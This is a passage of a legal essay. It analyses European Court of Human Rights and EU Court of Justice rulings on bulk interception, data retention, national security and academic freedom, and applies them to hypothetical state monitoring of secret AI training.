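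The Court gave several reasons for not applying the *Zakharov* rules to bulk interception. States mostly aim it at communications that cross their borders, and often at people abroad whom they could not monitor in other ways. They use it more to gather foreign intelligence and to detect cyberattacks, spies and terrorists early than to investigate a particular crime. A service looking for an unidentified threat cannot say in advance which offence or people it is investigating. The Court therefore found the first two of the six safeguards hard to apply and the requirement of reasonable suspicion less relevant.

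Judge Pinto de Albuquerque called the argument circular in a separate opinion. In his account, the British government said that bulk interception could not require suspicion because it was untargeted, and that it was untargeted because it did not require suspicion. He also disputed the facts. The government had acknowledged that analysts might run many thousands of searches a week of traffic data relating to people in the United Kingdom, and such searches are difficult to describe as foreign intelligence.

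### Four stages, with more interference at each

The Court divided bulk interception into four stages, though it accepted that in practice they can overlap:

1. The service intercepts communications and traffic data and stores them for a time. Most of this material belongs to people in whom it has no interest.
2. Computers search the material with selectors, which can be a person's email address or a more complex query.
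3. An analyst examines the selected material.
4. The service keeps and uses the results, for example in an intelligence report, and may share them with others.

The Court held that Article 8 applies at every stage of bulk interception, rejecting the British government's argument that the only meaningful interference occurred when the service selected a communication for examination. It did not consider the interference "particularly significant" when the service intercepted material and immediately discarded some of it. It called for the strongest safeguards at the end of the process, when an analyst reads a message or studies a particular person.

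Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak thought this understated the interference at the first stage. At that stage the state already holds the communications of perhaps millions of people, who may change their behaviour because they suspect it. The Court of Justice gave much the same reason for treating the storage of phone records as a serious interference.

Because the interference with privacy grows as bulk interception proceeds, the Court requires what it calls "end-to-end safeguards". The authorities must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage. A body independent of the executive, which need not be a court, must authorise the operation at the outset. An independent authority must supervise the operation while it runs, and an independent body must review it afterwards.

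### Where Britain and Sweden fell short

The Court then listed eight matters that national law must clearly define. On the same day, the European Court of Human Rights (2021) applied the list in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, brought by a Swedish public-interest law organisation. The Court ruled against both countries, but for almost entirely different reasons.

| What national law must define | United Kingdom | Sweden |
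|---|---|---|
| Grounds for bulk interception | Fairly broad, so other safeguards had to compensate | Clearly limited |
| Circumstances in which the state may intercept a person's communications | Clear enough | Clear enough |
| Procedure for authorisation | Defect: a minister decided, without knowing the categories of selectors | A special court decides |
| Selecting, examining and using material | Defect: no prior check on selectors tied to a person | Adequate |
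| Passing material to others | Adequate | Defect: no duty to consider privacy before sharing abroad |
| Duration, storage and destruction | Adequate, but the law should have stated the actual storage periods | Defect: no rule on destroying material without personal data |
| Independent supervision | Effective | Effective |
| Independent review afterwards | Robust | Defect: the supervisor also handled complaints and gave no reasons |

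The Court named three fundamental defects in the British system. The Secretary of State, a government minister, issued the warrants alone. Applications for a warrant did not have to state the categories of selectors, so nobody could assess them in advance. And an analyst could add a selector tied to an identifiable person without anyone else's prior approval. The analyst had to choose a reason from a drop-down menu and add a written explanation, which an independent commissioner could audit later. The Court thought well of the commissioner, whose office inspected 970 warrants in 2016, but found that later checks could not make up for the lack of earlier ones. By the time of the judgment, Britain had replaced the law with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which introduced prior approval by a judge.

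Sweden already required judicial approval for bulk interception. Its signals intelligence agency, the FRA, must apply to the Foreign Intelligence Court and specify the intelligence it needs, the bearers it wants to use and at least the categories of selectors. Except in urgent cases, a privacy representative attends the hearing and argues for the public interest. A permit lasts up to six months, and each extension requires a full new examination.

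But the FRA could send intelligence abroad without weighing its value against the privacy of the people concerned or checking whether the recipient would protect the material. The Court considered this more serious than the gap in the rules on destroying material. The inspectorate that supervised the FRA also handled complaints, so it could end up judging its own work, and it told complainants only that it had carried out an investigation. The Court found a violation by 15 votes to two.

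Britain and Sweden had different strengths, and each made up for the other's weaknesses, so the two judgments are useful to a legislature drafting a new law. The British Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints from anyone who suspects surveillance and gives reasoned, binding rulings. The Court cited it as proof that such review can coexist with secrecy. A state that combined Swedish authorisation with a British-style tribunal and proper rules on sharing would meet most of the requirements.

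### Searching cross-border traffic for signs of AI training

Suppose a European intelligence service believes someone abroad is secretly training a prohibited AI model. It wants to tap several international cables and search the traffic for terms typical of AI training, such as the names of programs that split a run across many chips and the error messages those programs produce. Assume also that national law allows bulk interception for this purpose. Sweden's permitted purposes cover the proliferation of weapons and "similar specified products", and serious external threats to infrastructure. Pinto de Albuquerque thought both categories too vague, so a state would be safer with a law that names AI.

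Before the service copies anything, it must get approval from a body independent of the government. The application must state the purpose, the cables or routes, and the types of search terms. "Technical terms used in large training runs" would probably be specific enough, but "anything about AI" would probably be too broad. The body must also consider whether the operation is necessary and proportionate. It might ask, for example, whether the customer records of a few data centres would reveal a training run with less intrusion. The approval must have a time limit.

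The authorising body does not have to approve every search term in advance, because the Court accepted that services use too many and change them too often. But the service must keep detailed records, and the supervisor must be able to check whether each choice of term was proportionate. This check would be very important in monitoring AI developers, because the error messages in their emails also appear in those of students, start-ups and hospital researchers. The Court of Justice requires reliable search patterns when providers automatically analyse everyone's traffic data. The Strasbourg Court has set no comparable standard of accuracy for search terms, so protection would depend largely on how strict the supervisor was.

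An analyst then examines the matches. Under the British rules, which the Court largely accepted on this point, the analyst first had to record why access to a communication was necessary and proportionate, and whether less intrusive means could provide the information. Access was limited to a defined period.

Encryption will often prevent the service from reading the content, but the service can still study the traffic data, which could show large, regular transfers between a few sites. In *Big Brother Watch*, the Court was not persuaded that collecting such data in bulk is necessarily less intrusive than collecting content. It requires the same basic safeguards for both, although the detailed rules may differ. For up to several months, Britain kept traffic data that had matched no search, so that analysts could piece together threats from fragments. The Court accepted this but said the law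 should have disclosed the time limit. A similar retention rule would help a service if evidence of a training run became visible only over many weeks.

National law must set out when the service may send its findings to a foreign partner. The service must make sure that the partner can store them securely and will restrict further disclosure, and an independent body must control such transfers. The Court found no violation in the British rules on receiving intercepted material from foreign agencies. Under these rules, British services could not deliberately get around their own law by making a request to an ally, and they had to protect the material as if they had intercepted it themselves.

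### When the selector is a named researcher

Suppose several matches involve the same university researcher, and an analyst wants to search the collected traffic for her email address. The Court calls the address a "strong selector" because it singles out an individual. The service must justify using her address in particular, taking account of necessity and proportionality, and record its reasons. Someone other than the analyst must verify that justification objectively before the search begins.

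The verifier can be a colleague in the same service. The three judges who wrote the joint opinion found this insufficient because a colleague is unlikely to judge the request impartially. They would have required court approval and evidence that the person may be involved in activities that threaten a specific national security interest, or may be in contact with people who are. Swedish law is closer to their view, since the Foreign Intelligence Court must verify that a selector directly related to a specific person is of "exceptional importance" for the operation. However, the Strasbourg judges never learned how the Swedish court applied this test in practice.

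Oddly, a researcher who lives in the country monitoring her has less protection against a bulk search than against a phone tap. To tap her phone, the authorities would need reasonable suspicion and independent authorisation directed at her. To search traffic already collected in bulk for her address, they would need only the approval of the wider operation and an internal check. The Court explained the difference by noting that a selector catches only messages that pass through the chosen cables and does not monitor the person's devices. Pinto de Albuquerque replied that a selector can also find what other people write about her, and he feared that services would use bulk interception to avoid individual warrants. The Court said that whether less intrusive measures are available against people inside the country is relevant to proportionality, so she could argue that the state should have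 sought an ordinary warrant.

Further rules apply if the service searches for a journalist with whom an AI researcher has discussed safety problems at an AI company. A judge or another independent decision-maker must approve any selector known to be connected to a journalist, and must find an "overriding requirement in the public interest". If the service comes across confidential journalistic material by accident, it needs the same kind of approval to keep storing and examining that material. Britain had neither rule, so the Court also found a violation of Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. The Court developed these protections for the press, so the researcher would have to persuade it to extend them to her.

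### Encryption and retention since 2021

In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a Telegram user challenged a law that required messaging services to store all users' communications and help the security services decrypt them. Telegram argued that it could not open the end-to-end encrypted chats of a few suspects without weakening encryption for everyone. The Court found a violation of Article 8 and held that a decryption duty with this effect was disproportionate. A state that ordered messaging companies to build a backdoor into their encryption to help it look for AI developers would face the same objection.

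The Court went further than it had in the British and Swedish cases, finding that the law impaired "the very essence" of the right to private life. Duroy and Scheinin stress this finding in *National Security as Exception* (2026), a working paper from the European University Institute. They point out that the wording closely follows *Schrems*, the Luxembourg judgment on generalised access to content, except that the Strasbourg Court added "and without sufficient safeguards". They recognise that a government could therefore argue that generalised access would be lawful with better safeguards, but they reject that reading.

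They find *Podchasov* hard to reconcile with the British and Swedish judgments, unless the Court trusts some governments more than others. They note that those two cases primarily involved traffic data, but think the tension remains because precise location tracking has broken down the distinction between traffic data and content. Both judgments also covered the content of messages. The Russian system differed more clearly in combining the storage of all users' communications, direct access for the security services and a duty to decrypt.

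Two days after *Podchasov*, the Court decided *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024). Slovenian law had required telecoms companies to store everyone's traffic and location data for 14 months, and prosecutors had used such data against a judge accused of taking bribes. The Court found that both the general and indiscriminate retention of the data and the authorities' later access to it violated Article 8. Its position on data retention is close to that of the EU court in Luxembourg. A government could not rely on *Big Brother Watch* to defend making telecoms companies store everyone's records in case some of them later helped to trace an AI developer.

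In later judgments, the Court has also tested whether safeguards work in practice, a requirement it emphasised in *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022). In *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (2024), it found violations in Poland's rules on secret surveillance and on the retention of communications data. Duroy and Scheinin see signs of stronger protection in these cases, but wonder whether the Court will be as demanding with Western European states.

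### Has procedure replaced proportionality?

The judges who wrote separately in the British case agreed that Britain had violated Article 8 but objected to the reasoning. Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak complained that the Court requires a state's law to define the eight matters, but mostly does not say how strict the definitions must be. The Court also assesses the system as a whole, so a strong safeguard can compensate for a weak one. The three judges thought that nothing should be able to replace a minimum safeguard.

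Zalnieriute's case note *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2022) calls the judgment "highly permissive" even though the Court found violations. Duroy and Scheinin, who develop the criticism furthest, argue that the Court examines only the legal framework and leaves the rest to the state, although it says that it considers legality and necessity together. They found that, where the Court gives its own assessment in the two judgments, the word "proportionality" always refers to the task of national authorities. They conclude that national security has become a de facto exception to the right to privacy, when it should be an aim that the state has to pursue proportionately.

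Duroy and Scheinin want the Court to carry out a full proportionality test, and they doubt it would show that bulk interception improves security much. They cite SURVEILLE, an EU-funded research project that in 2015 rated mass surveillance as only moderately useful for detecting threats. They argue that terrorists are so rare among a network's users that searching everyone's messages cannot be a useful way to find them. They also examined six British success stories published in 2015. By their reading, the authorities in at least four of these cases used bulk data to follow up an existing suspicion.

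The Court relied on Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who had studied a great deal of secret material and concluded that no alternative could replace bulk interception. But the judges had not seen that material.

One argument for the Court's approach is that hostile actors change their devices and digital identities too fast for older surveillance methods. An intervening government made this argument in a submission summarised in the European Court of Human Rights' *Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden*, and concluded that the Court should assess whether the procedural safeguards are adequate overall. An international court cannot easily judge whether a secret operation's benefits outweighed its harms, but it can check whether a minister approved it alone. Duroy and Scheinin acknowledge that some scholars also regard the emphasis on procedure as proper restraint towards national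 authorities, who know more about the threats they face.

Pinto de Albuquerque thought the Court had limited itself unnecessarily. The British tribunal and the commissioner had seen secret material, and he believed the Strasbourg judges could have insisted on the evidence they needed. His point is fair, though not every government would have complied.

Britain and Sweden both lost under the procedural approach, but either country could correct every defect the Court found and continue to intercept as much as before. A government with a well-designed system for monitoring AI might therefore never have to show the Court that searching for training terms finds any secret projects. Judges who applied the test that Duroy and Scheinin want would ask for that evidence first. A government might answer that a large training run spread over several sites leaves more traces than a terrorist plot, but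 it would have to prove this.

### Two courts, two standards

The Strasbourg Court differs most from the Court of Justice in Luxembourg when the threat is uncertain. The Court of Justice requires a state to show a genuine threat to national security before ordering general retention of traffic and location data, but the Strasbourg Court lets states intercept in bulk to discover unknown threats. The Strasbourg Court also did not object in principle to British law allowing bulk interception against serious crime, although the Court of Justice does not accept serious crime as a justification for general retention.

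Norway, which intervened in the British case, urged the Strasbourg judges not to import the Court of Justice's stricter concepts. Duroy and Scheinin think that the Court of Justice has since begun to follow Strasbourg, starting when it accepted general data retention for national security in 2020. *Škoberne* suggests that the influence runs both ways, because in that case Strasbourg moved towards the Court of Justice.

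The applicable standard depends partly on how the state obtains the traffic. If it orders a telecoms company to store data or hand them over, EU law applies, as it did to the French and Belgian retention rules. If an intelligence service taps a cable itself and imposes no duty on a provider, the ePrivacy Directive does not apply, and the main limits come from the Convention and the national constitution. A government could therefore face a more lenient test for reading messages directly than for ordering a company to keep records of them. However, services often need the cable operator's help, and a law that compels this help may make the stricter EU rules apply.

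## Would preventing dangerous AI count as national security?

European courts accept more intrusive monitoring for national security than for any other purpose. Under the Court of Justice's case law, only national security can justify storing everyone's traffic and location data. Classifying a measure as national security can also take it outside EU law, and therefore outside the Charter. A government that wants to search for secret AI projects therefore has two reasons to call them a threat to national security.

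### Who handles the data

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Governments long argued that EU law therefore did not apply to the work of their intelligence services. Britain made this argument in *Privacy International* (2020), a case about a 1984 law that let ministers order telecoms companies to hand over users' traffic and location data in bulk to the intelligence agencies. The campaign group Privacy International had complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which asked the Court of Justice whether EU law applied.

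The Court held that a state does not escape EU law merely by acting for national security. The ePrivacy Directive excludes the state's own activities but covers what providers do with data, including passing customers' records to an agency. The Court then ruled against the British scheme on the merits. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020), a press release on this case and *La Quadrature du Net*, treats both general retention and general transmission to the authorities as unlawful. But under the exception for a serious threat, a state may make companies store everyone's data, though it may not make them send all of it to an intelligence agency.

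As with cable tapping, an agency that collects the data itself is bound by the Convention and the national constitution rather than by EU law. Police forces gain less from collecting data themselves, because a separate EU directive governs how they use personal data.

This boundary produces odd results when applied to AI developers. If a state ordered data centres to report their customers, the companies would be processing personal data under EU law, and the Charter would most likely apply even if the order cited national security. If an intelligence service hacked the same data centre and copied the customer list, the Charter would probably not apply, although the intrusion would be worse.

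### What the Court of Justice means by national security

In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union defined national security as the state's interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. The Court said this covers preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, and in particular activities that directly threaten society, the population or the state itself, such as terrorism.

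A state that wants to order general retention needs "sufficiently solid grounds" for believing that a threat to national security is genuine and present or foreseeable. Normally a retention law must connect the data it covers with the aim it pursues, but when such a threat exists, the Court accepts that it supplies the connection for every user in the country.

Because this allows so much, the Court requires, in addition to a time limit, that a court or an independent body whose decisions bind the government be able to check that the threat exists.

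The same need for evidence explains why, in the Irish murder case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) refused to treat even the gravest crimes as threats to national security. A threat to national security requires "sufficiently concrete circumstances", whereas serious crime is a general and permanent risk in any society. The Court also feared that a category between national security and public security would let states use powers reserved for the former to protect the latter.

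### Exceptions that governments keep renewing

In France, the prime minister's *Décret no 2021-1363 du 20 octobre 2021* (2021) ordered providers to keep certain connection data for a year because of a "serious and current" threat to national security. *Décret n° 2022-1327 du 17 octobre 2022* (2022) repeated the order a year later in the same terms. Because of renewals like this, Berthélémy and Lund call the exception permanent in practice in France and Denmark.

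Danish law allows general retention orders for at most one year at a time. The justice ministry (Justitsministeriet) used the Court's formula about a genuine and present or foreseeable threat in its 2022 order and again in Justitsministeriet (2025). The latest order, Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse om generel og udifferentieret registrering af trafikdata*, dates from 20 March 2026. It covers calls, text messages, the location of the phone masts used and the addresses on emails sent through providers' own services.

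The ministry published its reasons in an annex, which indicates what evidence a government considers sufficient. It asked the prosecution service and the security agencies for information, then found that terrorism, espionage and cyberattacks each posed a serious, genuine and present threat for the next 12 months. For terrorism, it cited a threat level of four out of five and four convictions in 2025. The evidence on the other two was less concrete. Prosecutors had brought no espionage charges in 2025, and the ministry knew of none for cyberattacks on national security, but it held that this did not change its assessment. The civil-security agency rated the threat of destructive cyberattacks as medium and that of cyberespionage as very high.

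A lack of prosecutions does not prove that there are no spies, because spies try hard to avoid being caught. But if neither convictions nor their absence can change the result, it is hard to say what would end the retention. Rojszczak, in *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data*, argues that courts may examine whether a state's reliance on the exception is legitimate, and criticises the approach of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In Denmark, Foreningen imod Ulovlig Logning, an association against unlawful data retention, has complained to the Strasbourg Court. In its *Reply to Government's Observations*, it counts 16 years of general and indiscriminate retention.

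### Does dangerous AI fit the definition?

The scale of the harm is the easier part for a government to establish. An AI system that shut down power grids or payment systems, or helped someone make a biological weapon, would threaten the population directly. The Court's definition refers to activities capable of such harm and does not require a foreign enemy or a political motive. A government could therefore argue that a reckless training run threatens national security even if the developer means well.

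Attacks that people carry out with AI need no new legal category. The Danish ministry already treats cyberattacks as a threat to national security in their own right, and an attack is no less serious because software planned it. The Danish order also offers a less obvious basis for monitoring AI developers. Its section on espionage covers foreign attempts to obtain technology and knowledge, especially where research has military uses, and the military intelligence service calls China's efforts to transfer knowledge the greatest threat to Danish research, innovation and technology. A state could therefore justify some monitoring of AI laboratories as protection against theft, without having to persuade a judge that AI might escape human control.

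If a state has already ordered data to be retained because of terrorism and espionage, its authorities could ask to search the stored records for a dangerous AI project. The Court ties access to the purpose of the storage, and the government would argue that this purpose is national security as a whole. A developer would answer that the government justified the storage by proving a terrorist threat and is now using the records to look for AI engineers. The Court has not settled this question.

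Loss of control is harder to fit into the case law, because the state would have to show that the threat is genuine and at least foreseeable, and experts disagree widely about whether and when advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The Court requires both a serious threat and solid grounds for believing in it. Supporters of monitoring may argue that even a small chance of an enormous disaster is serious, but the size of the possible harm probably cannot make up for weak evidence that it will occur. The EU AI Act's category of "systemic risk" would not provide solid grounds by itself, because it is meant to identify which models need stricter supervision.

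The Danish assessment also identifies the sources of the threat, such as Islamic State and the Russian intelligence services, and describes what they intended and could do. It names no danger from AI itself. Most AI developers don't want to hurt anyone, and the fear is that one of them will do so by accident. In 2020 the Court rejected a Hungarian law that made organisations with foreign funding register and declare their donors. Hungary had invoked public security, but it had presumed that foreign money was dangerous without showing a genuine threat. A law that treated every large AI project as a danger to the nation would be open to the same criticism.

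The danger from AI also has no obvious end date. A terrorist campaign can stop and a hostile government can fall, but the knowledge of how to train a dangerous model would remain, and would probably spread as computing became cheaper. The danger would then look much like the "general and permanent risk" that the Court distinguishes from a threat to national security. Denmark and France have shown that a government can renew a one-year order repeatedly, but a persistent threat that agencies document each year is a better basis for renewal than the continued existence of a technology.

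A government would have a much stronger case if it had intelligence about a particular project, for example that a criminal group had stolen a model capable of attacking power grids and was preparing to modify it at several unknown sites. The group, the danger and the probable timetable would be specific enough for a judge to examine, and the monitoring order could lapse once the authorities found the model. No European court has decided such a case, so this is an inference, but the existing tests fit it far better than they fit a general fear of AI.

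### The duty to protect life

The state can also argue that human-rights law obliges it to act. Article 2 of the Convention requires states to protect life as well as refrain from taking it. In *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the Strasbourg Court held that the authorities must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life. The case concerned a teacher who had killed a pupil's father, and the Court found that the police had not had such knowledge. It also held that police must respect other people's rights, including privacy, when preventing crime.

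*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) is closer to the AI debate because it concerned a dangerous activity rather than a single attacker. In 1993 a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip killed 39 people in the houses below. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The Court found a violation of Article 2 and held that states must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities. If a government had a comparable warning about a particular AI system, this judgment would support sending in inspectors.

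The Court went further in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), ruling that Switzerland had done too little to limit climate change. An association of older Swiss women brought the case, saying that heatwaves endangered them. The Court upheld the association's claim even though the victims of a future heatwave are unknown and Switzerland causes only a small part of the warming. It found a violation of Article 8, on private and family life, and did not rule on Article 2, though it noted that the principles under the two articles are largely the same.

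The climate judgment helps a government show that a distant, global danger can fall within its human-rights duties. But the judges relied on a scientific consensus that states had endorsed and on targets that states had accepted in treaties. There is no similar agreement about AI. The Court also left states wide freedom to choose how to act, so even if the comparison succeeded, they would have to do something about dangerous AI but would not have to intercept messages.

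*The Court confirms that EU law precludes the general and indiscriminate retention* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the Irish case, acknowledges that the Charter obliges states to protect people's physical and mental integrity. But the Court held that duties to act effectively against crime cannot justify storing the data of practically the whole population. The duty to protect life therefore strengthens the case for supervising risky projects more than the case for monitoring everyone to find them.

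### What an emergency would change

Article 15 of the Convention lets a state suspend some of its obligations in time of war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The Strasbourg Court understands this as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. The state must notify the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, and it may suspend obligations only as far as the situation strictly requires.

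An AI system already spreading through hospital and electricity networks might qualify as an emergency, but a forecast that AI will become dangerous within a decade would hardly do so. The state would not have to wait for deaths. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the threat of al-Qaeda attacks was an emergency before any had taken place in Britain. The Court also noted that it had never required an emergency to be temporary, so the lack of an end date to the AI threat would matter less there than it does at the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

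During such an emergency, the government could perhaps let police search data centres without a warrant, or forbid developers to publish a model's files. It could not punish a researcher for a training run that was legal at the time, because Article 15 does not let governments suspend the ban on retroactive punishment or the ban on torture and inhuman treatment. It would also have to treat people who pose the same danger equally. Britain lost the 2009 case because it had detained foreign terrorist suspects without trial but not equally dangerous British ones. Emergency powers that applied only to Chinese AI researchers would be open to the same objection.

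A derogation might add little to states' surveillance powers, since the Strasbourg Court already allows bulk interception with safeguards in normal times. It would also leave EU law partly in place. The Charter has no emergency clause of its own. According to its official explanations, states may use Article 15 of the Convention when acting to defend the country in war or to maintain law and order, but it is unsettled how far this would loosen the Charter's limits on orders to providers.

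Laws passed after a shock can also outlast it. Duroy and Scheinin recall that in October 2015 the European Parliament praised a method for assessing the ethics and legality of surveillance technologies. Terrorists attacked Paris two weeks later, and by 2 December the EU had a proposal for a counter-terrorism directive, drafted without a human-rights assessment. France declared a state of emergency after the attacks and notified a derogation. It soon used its new powers to place climate activists under house arrest before the UN climate conference in Paris, although nobody suspected them of terrorism.

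## Does academic freedom give AI researchers extra protection?

A researcher who objects to monitoring can invoke Article 13 of the Charter as well as the right to privacy. Article 13 provides that the arts and scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and that academic freedom "shall be respected". This gives universities a useful extra argument, especially against a duty to get official approval before research begins. The article does not exempt anyone from monitoring, and no European court has decided whether it covers the companies that train the largest AI models.

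### Two sentences, two wordings

The official explanations to the Charter give no reason for the different wording. The first sentence mentions no institution, so the activity it protects is in principle open to anyone, whereas the second concerns a freedom that many countries associate with universities and their staff. The Charter also uses "respected" for the freedom and pluralism of the media and for the freedom to found schools, so the drafters may have chosen the word for freedoms that depend on institutions the state should leave alone.

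In the opening chapter of the essay collection *Mapping Article 13* (2026), Vasiliki Kosta of Leiden University concludes that courts can enforce the article's second sentence and that the Court of Justice has settled this point. A government could otherwise have argued that the word "respected" made the sentence only a principle. Under the Charter, people can enforce rights in court, while principles mainly guide legislation.

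The general conditions for limiting Charter rights apply to freedom of research, despite the words "free of constraint". The Charter's explanations add that people must exercise this freedom with regard to human dignity and within the limits that Article 10 of the Convention allows for expression. The Charter also prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings. A legislature can therefore ban some research outright if it has good enough reasons, and an AI developer cannot win a case just by showing that a law constrains research.

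### The law aimed at one university

In April 2017 Hungary hurriedly adopted new rules for foreign universities. They mainly affected the Central European University (CEU), a private university in Budapest founded by the financier George Soros and accredited in the United States. A university from outside the European Economic Area could now award degrees in Hungary only if its home country had concluded a treaty about it with Hungary. Foreign universities also had to teach in their home country, which CEU did not do.

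The European Commission sued, and in *European Commission v Hungary* (2020) the Court of Justice of the European Union found that both conditions broke Hungary's commitments under world trade law, and that the second also broke EU rules on free movement. The Court also found a violation of Article 13 and of the freedoms to found educational establishments and to conduct a business. Kosta describes the judgment as the only one so far on Article 13. Olga Ceran, a legal scholar, noted in Verfassungsblog's *Hitting the Mark?* (2025) that another action alleging a breach of the article, over conditions attached to EU funds, was then pending.

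The Court recognised several dimensions of academic freedom. The individual dimension covers the freedom to communicate, do research and publish the results. The institutional dimension protects the autonomy of universities, so a state can violate academic freedom without silencing any professor. According to Kosta, the Court also recognised that the state has a duty to protect universities from threats to their autonomy, whatever the source. This duty has the weakest basis of the three, because the Court took it from a 1997 UNESCO recommendation and did not need to apply it, as the threat in this case came from the Hungarian state.

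The test for a limitation was easy to meet because the Court asked whether the conditions were "capable of endangering" the universities' academic activity in Hungary, and did not require proof that any research had stopped. That would help a university challenge a new AI monitoring law before the law had visibly harmed research.

The judgment is less helpful on justification. Hungary said it wanted to protect public order, prevent fraud and ensure good teaching. The Court rejected these reasons in the part on trade, and in the part on the Charter it only referred back to that analysis. In *Finally* (Verfassungsblog, 2020), Renáta Uitz, who worked at CEU, expected human-rights lawyers to complain about this shortcut. The shortcut matters for AI because a government worried about a dangerous model would have a more credible aim than Hungary had, and the Court has never weighed such an aim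 against the freedom of research.

Uitz also describes how little the victory helped the university. Hungary never formally revoked CEU's licence, which left the university without direct legal recourse, and the Hungarian Constitutional Court suspended CEU's complaint to wait for the EU Court of Justice's ruling. That ruling came three and a half years after the law, when CEU had already moved to Vienna.

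The Court could apply the Charter only because the Hungarian rules affected trade commitments and free movement, which are matters of EU law. The Charter would clearly apply to a duty in an EU regulation on AI. It might not apply to a national duty that covered only the country's own public universities, and those universities would then have to rely on the national constitution or the Convention.

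### How Strasbourg protects academics

The Convention does not mention academic freedom. The Strasbourg Court protects it mainly as part of freedom of expression, under Article 10, and most of the Court's academic freedom cases concern what academics say in public.

In *Sorguç v. Turkey* (2009), a professor had handed out a conference paper criticising how Turkish universities examined assistant professors. A colleague whom the paper did not name sued for defamation and won damages. The Strasbourg Court found a violation and stressed that academics must be free to criticise the system they work in. *Mustafa Erdoğan and Others v. Turkey* (2014) concerned a professor of constitutional law who had questioned the competence of judges after they dissolved a political party. The Court again found a violation, and held that courts must carefully scrutinise any restriction on academics' freedom to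 carry out research and publish their findings.

Three of the judges in that case proposed a test for whether academic freedom protects a statement made outside the university. The speaker must be an academic, and the statement must fall within the speaker's research and rest on professional expertise. A computer scientist who warned on television that a company's model was unsafe would easily meet this test, but the same scientist's views on pensions would have only the ordinary protection of free speech.

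*Kula v. Turkey* (2018) is closer to a monitoring scheme because it involved permission. A university reprimanded a professor who had taken part in a television programme in another city after being refused permission to go. Although the penalty was mild, the Court found a violation because the Turkish courts had not given adequate reasons for it and even a small sanction can discourage people from speaking. An AI researcher could use the same argument if a regulator only warned them for attending a conference without clearance.

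Academics can also rely on Article 8, which protects private life at work as well as at home. In *Antović and Mirković v. Montenegro* (2017), two mathematics professors objected to cameras their university had installed in lecture theatres. The Court held that the filming interfered with their private life because teachers interact with students and develop relationships in lecture theatres. It found a violation because the cameras did not meet the conditions in Montenegro's own law. The reasoning would extend naturally to software that recorded everything a university's AI group did on its computers.

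The Court was much less sympathetic to a researcher who wanted to keep data from others. In *Gillberg v. Sweden* (2012), a professor at the University of Gothenburg had studied children with attention disorders and promised the families confidentiality. Two outside researchers obtained court rulings that gave them access to the files, subject to conditions. The professor refused to comply, colleagues destroyed the files, and a Swedish court convicted him of misuse of office. He argued that the Convention protected his refusal, but the Strasbourg Court held that neither Article 8 nor Article 10 applied.

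Ownership was central to that decision. The files belonged to the university, a public body, and a right to withhold them would have impinged on the other researchers' right to receive information. The Court also rejected a comparison with journalists who protect their sources, because a journalist's information generally belongs to the journalist or the publisher. An AI researcher at a public university therefore has little chance of using Article 10 to keep experimental records from someone with a legal right to see them. *Gillberg* does not settle the different cases of a company that owns its records or a researcher whose files an intelligence service secretly copies.

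### Universities, companies and lone programmers

A university group has the clearest claim under Article 13. Its members do scientific research, and the university can defend its own autonomy alongside them. The university does not have to be public, since CEU was private.

Researchers at companies, the target of most monitoring proposals, have less certain protection. The first sentence of Article 13 of the Charter helps them because it protects research wherever it takes place. Kosta and Ceran (2025), in *Academic Freedom Monitor 2024*, a study for the European Parliament, found that most EU constitutions, including those of Germany, Poland, Portugal and Greece, protect something like "freedom of science", which lawyers typically understand to cover everyone engaged in scientific work. Where Charter rights result from constitutional traditions common to the member states, courts must interpret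 them in harmony with those traditions. But Belgium, Ireland and the Netherlands have no explicit provision on scientific or academic freedom, and Kosta and Ceran warn that the scope of protection differs even between countries with similar wording. A common tradition certainly exists for universities, but someone would have to prove that it extends to company laboratories.

EU legislation doesn't settle the matter either. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, points out that no EU instrument yet defines research in its operative provisions. The introductory text of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific research, but it is a guide to interpreting the GDPR, not the Charter. In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a definition to the GDPR itself. Wyber expects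 that it could become a reference point for other EU laws, although legislation cannot narrow a Charter right.

The answer may depend largely on why the law protects science. Kosta notes that the Court has not said, and groups the usual justifications under the search for truth, the needs of democracy and personal autonomy. If the purpose is to advance knowledge, a company that publishes its experiments has a good claim, but keeping every result secret would weaken it. The democratic argument favours people who inform public debate, including some company researchers but few product teams. The autonomy argument would protect a programmer working alone at home as much as a professor.

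It would therefore make sense for protection to depend on the work, not the employer. A company team that tests why language models give false answers, and reports its methods, is doing research in any ordinary sense. A team that adapts a finished model for an insurance firm's website probably isn't. Training a new frontier model falls in between, since it involves experiments but aims at a product. A court could protect the experiments and still treat the commercial launch as business.

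Even if Article 13 applies, it is unclear who could invoke it. Engineers might claim the freedom to do research, but that would hardly entitle them to ignore their employer's choice of projects. The company might claim it too, though the Court has recognised institutional autonomy only for higher education. A company has a safer claim under the freedom to conduct a business, which the Court also found Hungary had violated. But that freedom protects commercial activity and gives science no special weight.

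The first sentence of Article 13 arguably covers serious research by a programmer who belongs to no institution, and the Strasbourg Court has protected researchers outside universities under Article 10. The claim is stronger the more the work resembles scholarship, with a method that others can check. A hobbyist who publishes code without any research purpose can still rely on freedom of expression.

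### Notification, prior review and disclosure

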